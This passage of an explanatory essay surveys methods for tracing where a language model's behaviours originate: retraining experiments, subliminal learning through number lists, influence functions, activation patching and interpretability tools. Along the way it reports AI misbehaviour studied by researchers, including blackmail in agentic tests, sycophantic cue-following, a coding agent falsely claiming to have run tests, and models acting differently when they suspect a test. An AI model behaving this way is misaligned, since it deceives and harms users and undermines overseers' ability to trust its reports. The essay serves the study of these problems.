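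They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and a job. Adding tools to the safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

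Much of this evidence is about how to fix the misbehaviour rather than what caused it, and nobody retrained Claude on data without science fiction. The best evidence against the first two explanations is that misbehaviour decreased during reinforcement learning, when the suspected rewards should have increased it.

Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude refusing to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. A much smaller set, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked far better. An investigator who searched the training data only for scenes of blackmail could therefore overlook the text that most affected the behaviour.

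Changing the training can sometimes show whether a wrong method is suppressing a correct one that the model has also learned. Yang and colleagues, who studied how models combine the endings of made-up words, tested whether this was why a small model copied the nearest example. They trained it with a penalty on the attention heads that favoured copying. Those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training a larger model to use definitions did produce the correct form, so the small model had probably never learned the correct method.

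### A preference hidden in numbers

Leaving data out works only if the experimenter can recognise the data that matter. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that an experimenter sometimes cannot do this just by reading the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and investigate it further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but in some cases it chose cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models,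 so the numbers probably don't contain a message that every reader could decode.

Similarly, the chick in Senchuk's thought experiment learned about seeds from red spots inside its eggshell, even though the spots did not look like a lesson about seeds. A developer who removed every mention of cats from the student's data would be wrong to conclude that the student's fondness for cats could not have come from that data.

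Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA, but only if that set was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, learned from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With the system prompt used in fine-tuning, up to 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, the figure at the same setting was 12.9%.

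Deleting the system prompt removes most of the preference, although the prompt only names the model and its maker and describes the model as a helpful assistant. Like the trigger phrase for gibberish, the prompt only brings out what training instilled. The effect is fragile, so it probably isn't a common source of unexplained habits. But it means that filtering a topic out of the training data cannot guarantee that a model learned nothing relevant to it, especially if the data include text written by another model.

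### Tracing a behaviour to particular examples

Retraining a model without each document in turn would show what each one contributed, but doing this for billions of documents is infeasible. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, by calculating how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the behaviour.

Let θ stand for the trained weights and *L*(*z*, θ) for the model's error on a training example *z*. Let *f*(θ) measure the behaviour, for instance by the probability of a flattering answer. The influence of the example is

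*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here ∇*L* measures how the error on the example changes as each weight changes, and ∇*f* measures the same for the behaviour. *H* is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the average error over all the training data curves around the trained weights. Dividing by *H* in effect accounts for how much the other examples limit the change in the weights. If there are *n* examples, removing *z* should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*n*.

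For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and training minimises the average error ½(θ − *x*)² over the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Training sets θ to their average, 5. Here *H* is 1, and if *f* is θ itself, ∇*f* is also 1. For the number 9, ∇*L* is 5 − 9, or −4, so its influence is 4, and removing it should lower θ by about 4/3, to 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 actually gives 3. The estimate is rough because the 9 was a third of the data. With a million numbers, the error would be negligible.

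The formula is harder to apply to language models. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, *H* would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error, but developers usually stop earlier. And a general habit such as flattery may depend on millions of examples that each contribute very little, so even the highest-ranked documents would explain almost none of it.

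The formula also ignores the order of the data, although Biderman and colleagues point out that data that comes later in training influences a model more. They distinguish between what an example would contribute on average if someone shuffled the data and trained again, and what it contributed to a particular model, given the order of that model's training data. Researchers often confuse the two. Tinbergen's question about ontogeny corresponds to the second, because it concerns the development of an individual.

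A simpler approach is to search the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, highlights passages that appear word for word in the training data, and links to the documents that contain them. This can show that a model has repeated a web page, but it does not prove that the page caused the answer, since the model might have written a common phrase anyway. The search can also miss influences because models paraphrase and generalise, and a search for "cat" would not find the lists of numbers.

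Developers can look for the origin of a behaviour in their training rewards as well as their training text. To find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI compared answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It suspects a feedback loop in which rewarded answers became training examples for later models. The company removed the reward and filtered the examples, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Retraining the same model without the reward would test more directly whether the reward was responsible.

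### What an outsider can do

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, counting each chip's hours separately. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $40,000 per model, and training all four with six random seeds each would cost nearly $1 million. The models are small by commercial standards and cannot carry out the long tasks with tools in which a modern agent might misbehave, so the researchers used questions with two options.

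Small models are also an uncertain guide to when a larger one will learn something. *LensLapse* reports when three Pythia models first ranked "Tokyo" as the most likely word to complete a sentence about Japan's capital. The smallest did so at training step 72,000, the middle one at 8,000 and the largest at 32,000.

An outsider without a large budget can still study models whose developers publish checkpoints and training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits collections such as Pythia and OLMo with making it possible to study systematically how behaviours form. Continuing to train a public model on added text is also fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues trained one model on their documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of the training that precedes the assistant stages. After those stages, it made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model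 trained on such documents throughout. Leaving text out is much more expensive, because training on it cannot be undone. The experimenter has to start again from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the text, or from random weights.

For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the training data nor the checkpoints. The o3 study was possible because Apollo Research worked with OpenAI. Other investigators can compare successive releases, but developers often change the data, the rewards and the architecture at the same time. If a habit first appears in a new release and persists when investigators remove the deployment factors, they can reasonably attribute it to the new training. They will usually have to ask the developer which part of that training was responsible.

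## What a model's internal activity shows about where a behaviour came from

Most people who investigate a language model cannot retrain it, but if they have its weights, they can record every number the model computes while it answers, change some of those numbers and see what happens to the answer. Ethologists had nothing comparable. In 1954 Lehrman objected that no one knew enough about the muscles and nerves of a young bearded tit to explain its display.

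In Tinbergen's terms, this work studies causation, and the investigator hopes to use the results to learn about ontogeny. The inference is limited because weights don't record which documents changed them, and two different courses of training could in principle produce the same weights. He et al. distinguish research that mainly analyses networks after training from "developmental interpretability", which draws conclusions from the training process itself. Even so, activity in a finished model can show which components produce a behaviour and whether they are responding to something in the context, and this rules out some possible histories of the behaviour.

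### Setting the context against what the model knows

The basic experiment uses a prompt that conflicts with what the model learned in training. For example, the prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, not Paris, and then ask where the tower is. An investigator can then use activation patching, the method Chen and colleagues used to trace flattery through a model's layers. This means copying one component's activity from a run without the false statement into the run with it. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component helped carry the statement's effect.

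The components that matter most here are the attention heads that copy information from the context and the feed-forward layers. The simplest copying heads, which researchers described in the early 2020s, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely. The feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers, process each position separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Kevin Meng and colleagues that a small, targeted change to a model's weights can alter a fact it states.

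*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a patient with a form of amnesia who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Attention responds to each new input, while the feed-forward weights stay as training left them. This division is only approximate, because training also sets the weights that determine what an attention head attends to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports that models store facts in a distributed way, so an investigator should not expect to find "Paris" in one place.

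Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a cue towards a wrong option. The cue could be a user's opinion ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example with the wrong label. The researchers ranked attention heads by how many of the answers changed by the cue each head could reverse by itself, then patched the top eight together on other questions. In three models with seven to nine billion weights, this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In a model with 14 billion weights, the effect was spread over more heads.

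In the three smaller models, all four kinds of cue affected the answer largely through the same few attention heads. The choice of B came from the context, since a cue naming C would have pushed the model towards C, but the tendency to follow such cues came from training. Patching helps to separate these two origins of the wrong answer by tracing the letter from the cue to the answer.

### A trigger seen from the inside

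A context can also change a model's answer without containing the new one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The added statement gave no reason to believe the wrong option. Goel and colleagues found that signs of harm in the text interacted with an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity) associated with refusing requests. This interaction made the heads that normally pick out the correct option attend to it less. When the researchers suppressed only that refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, even though the harmful statement was still in the prompt.

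This is good evidence for elicited behaviour. Deleting the statement would also have restored the correct answers, but it would not have shown whether the statement had misinformed the model or triggered a trained response. The correct answers returned while the statement was still present, which points to a trained response. It is less clear that the model deliberately withheld correct answers. Its 48.1% accuracy is about what guessing would give on two-option questions, so it may have become unable to identify the right answer. The researchers also describe these results as preliminary.

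### Finding out when a mechanism appeared

Identifying the eight heads that carry a habit doesn't show which stage of training produced it, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in earlier versions of the models.

Most of the pretrained models already followed cues when given the questions as plain text. This had been easy to miss because researchers usually compare models in chat format, where four of the six pretrained models could barely answer the questions and so gave few correct answers that a cue could change. In plain text, later training significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six models.

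Gupta and colleagues also copied the weights that determine what these heads attend to and what they pass on from the pretrained model into the finished assistant. The assistant followed cues about as often as before, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two versions.

Later training made the mechanism work in chats. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, it followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 conversations contained a cue, so a developer who searched them for examples of flattery would have found nothing to remove. Patching the top eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

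The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, then made the effect of cues stronger in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage, each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that gave the user's opinion, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's behaviour. In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers at first moved the behaviour as much, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets happened to include a layer with an important attention head from the same mechanism. For each model, they then tried 20 new random sets that avoided all the layers already implicated, and none moved the behaviour by as much as 30%.

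These are among the most detailed results so far on the history of a mechanism. Patching identified the eight heads, but showing when they were present required checkpoints from earlier in training. Someone with only the finished assistant could have found the same heads and still wrongly concluded that preference training had created them.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sometimes leaves marks that let someone who has never seen the data work out its subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty versions had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice and had become more generally misaligned. Another six had learned to hide a word in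 a guessing game, and the last, trained on lists of numbers, had a preference for cats.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned version and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five pieces of text in a passage, they recorded the activity in the middle layer, subtracted the original's activity from the fine-tuned version's, and averaged the difference over all the passages.

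They interpreted this average difference in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the words that the activity most resembled. For the cat-loving model, the ten most likely results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the difference to the model's activity while it answered everyday requests. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

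Minder and colleagues tested how informative the traces were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the traces and five chances to question both versions, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that had no traces but could question the models fifty times identified it for 39%. When graded on specific details, the agent with the traces earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

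This method comes closer than patching does to inferring a model's history from its internal activity. It worked even for the cat-loving model, although a person reading that model's training data would have found nothing about cats.

But the traces may be clear only because the training was so narrow. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by always representing cake a little, whatever it is reading. In support of this, cancelling the difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and in two of three models it improved predictions of ordinary text. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one Llama model, though, even a small amount of unrelated text also weakened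 the false facts the model was meant to learn. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left little or no detectable trace.

The absence of a trace is therefore weak evidence. An investigator could improve the chance of finding one by using text related to the behaviour. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted models' activity roughly three to five times as much on prompts about the subject of the fine-tuning as on neutral prompts. If a coding agent falsely claims to have run tests, the investigator should compare the versions on test reports as well as on random web pages. She needs the version from before the fine-tuning, which a developer may not have published.

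Shone and Dunlap found that comparing individual neurons, the small units inside the feed-forward layers, between two versions of a model also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The comparison suggested that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge hide the knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about circuit breaking. In one of their case studies, Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. If that is generally true, a difference between two versions shows what fine-tuning changed, but many of the functions involved will date from pretraining.

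### When context and training have the same effect inside

There is good evidence that learning from context and learning from training often produce the same activity inside a model, so an investigator often can't tell them apart by inspecting that activity.

Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question, which made a pretrained Llama model follow cues without further training. On questions chosen because an assistant model had followed the cue, the share of answers matching the cue rose from 22% to 69%. On a larger set of questions, patching six of the attention heads already identified undid about half of the changes the dialogue had caused.

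The researchers also calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' activity at one early layer, and added it to the pretrained model. On 120 questions, the altered model followed the cue 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. So a single shift in activity was enough to produce the trained habit, and eight turns of dialogue could produce part of it through some of the same heads. An investigator who found these heads active in a long chat could not tell from that alone whether the cause was fine-tuning or the earlier conversation.

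The resemblance between context and training has limits. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares ways of steering a model towards 500 concepts by adding to its internal activity. An "in-context direction", extracted without training, scored 0.166, while a shift found by training scored 0.867. With the extracted direction, the answers stayed relevant but barely included the concept. This may partly reflect a poor extraction method, but it suggests that context and training do not usually change a model's activity by the same simple shift.

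Dherin and colleagues prove that a context has exactly the same effect on one step of a model's calculation as a small change to its weights.

Consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the last word of a question when the model sees the question alone, and *a*′ its output when the context is there too. Both are lists of numbers. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying this list by a table of weights, *W*. The model with the context therefore calculates *Wa*′. It would get the same result from the question alone if we added this to *W*:

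Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), which is exactly what the context contributed. Δ*W* is the smallest change to *W* that does this.

For example, let *W* have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so that it doubles the first number and keeps the second. Suppose a question alone gives *a* = (1, 0), and adding the context changes this to *a*′ = (1, 1). Multiplying by *W* gives (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the new table, *W* + Δ*W*, has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the new table by the original (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the same result as *W* gives with the context.

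A different question gives (0, 1) alone and (1, 1) with the same context. The context should change the result from (0, 1) to (2, 1), but the new table gives (0, 1), the same result as without the context. This question needs its own Δ*W*, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0).

In the proof, the attention layer can be replaced by any layer that accepts a question with or without a context, as long as an ordinary layer follows it and *a* is not all zeros. This version leaves out the connections that carry information past a layer, but Dherin and colleagues also prove a more complicated version that includes them and covers a whole stack of layers. In a ten-layer model, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Fine-tuning the model on the examples also reduced its errors in much the same way as including them in its context did. But this model had learned only to fit straight-line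 relationships between numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which extends the theory, leaves models trained on language for later work.

A context does not alter the weights, and the model never calculates Δ*W*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the successive changes can be described as a kind of training partly because any series of additions can be written that way.

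The proof means that an investigator cannot tell from the activity after the feed-forward layer's first step whether one answer came from a context or from changed weights, because both could produce exactly the same numbers. She can still check earlier in the computation whether attention is drawing on the context, or compare the weights with a saved copy. She can also ask more questions, because retraining makes one change to *W* that applies to every question, while the weight change equivalent to a context differs from one question to the next. Dherin and colleagues could approximate a context with a single fixed change fitted to many questions, but they do not expect an exact match for models in general.

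Behrouz and colleagues go further and describe pretraining as a form of in-context learning, with all the training data as the context. On that view, training and use are the same process at different speeds. This may well help people design models that keep learning. But a present-day model's weights don't change after release, so what they held at release is still sharply distinct from what the model read later.

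### How reliable the tools are

Patching and comparing activity give numbers that someone has to interpret, while newer tools are meant to describe the activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description presumably contains much of the information in the activity.

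Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. An automated investigator given these descriptions also did better than others at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to that model's training data. The method does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

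Read-outs can also go wrong for technical reasons. Another Anthropic tool, the J-lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averaged over many positions in the text, and a few very noisy ones corrupted the result (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). An improved version, which mostly discards the noisy positions, finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

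Two of the leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team had a similar long-term aim, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why it now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate real incidents, which often depends on finding out "what contextual factors drove [the model's] decisions". Another is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less informative. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's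 internal activity directly, so the team evidently thinks these tools still need work.

### Adding internal evidence to an elimination test

Internal evidence is most useful where deleting something would change more than the investigator intends. Deleting a coding agent's memory, for example, also shortens its context and perhaps makes it more like a test. An investigator with access to the weights could instead leave the memory in place and block the agent's attention to it, either throughout the session or only while the agent writes its final report. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with a Llama model when a user disputed its correct answer. Blocking attention in six layers to the challenge and to a fixed reply after it reduced the rate at which the model gave up its answer from 37% to zero. Blocking it in random sets of six layers made no difference. This control is essential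 because any interference with a model may change what it does.

Internal evidence can also help when training and context would each be enough to produce the behaviour. If an assistant was trained to use kilometres and a saved note also asks for them, deleting the note doesn't change the unit. But the investigator can check whether any attention heads carry the unit from the note to the answer, and then replace their activity with activity from a run in which the note asks for miles. If the assistant switches to miles, those heads can control the unit even while the original note still asks for kilometres.

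It is harder to tell whether the context taught a behaviour or triggered one the model already had. In the multiple-choice experiments the investigator could trace a single letter, and in Goel and colleagues' experiment the suppressed feature had a fairly clear meaning. Gemini's reckless advice to a lonely person contains nothing so simple to trace. The investigator might find that eight examples of bad investment advice activated a pattern associated with recklessness, and that fine-tuning on bad advice activated it too. She would then know more about how the advice arose, but she would need an earlier checkpoint to find out whether the model already had the pattern.

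If an agent stops making false claims once its memory is removed, internal read-outs could also show whether it was only being careful because it suspected a test. For most commercial models, though, only the developer can make these checks.
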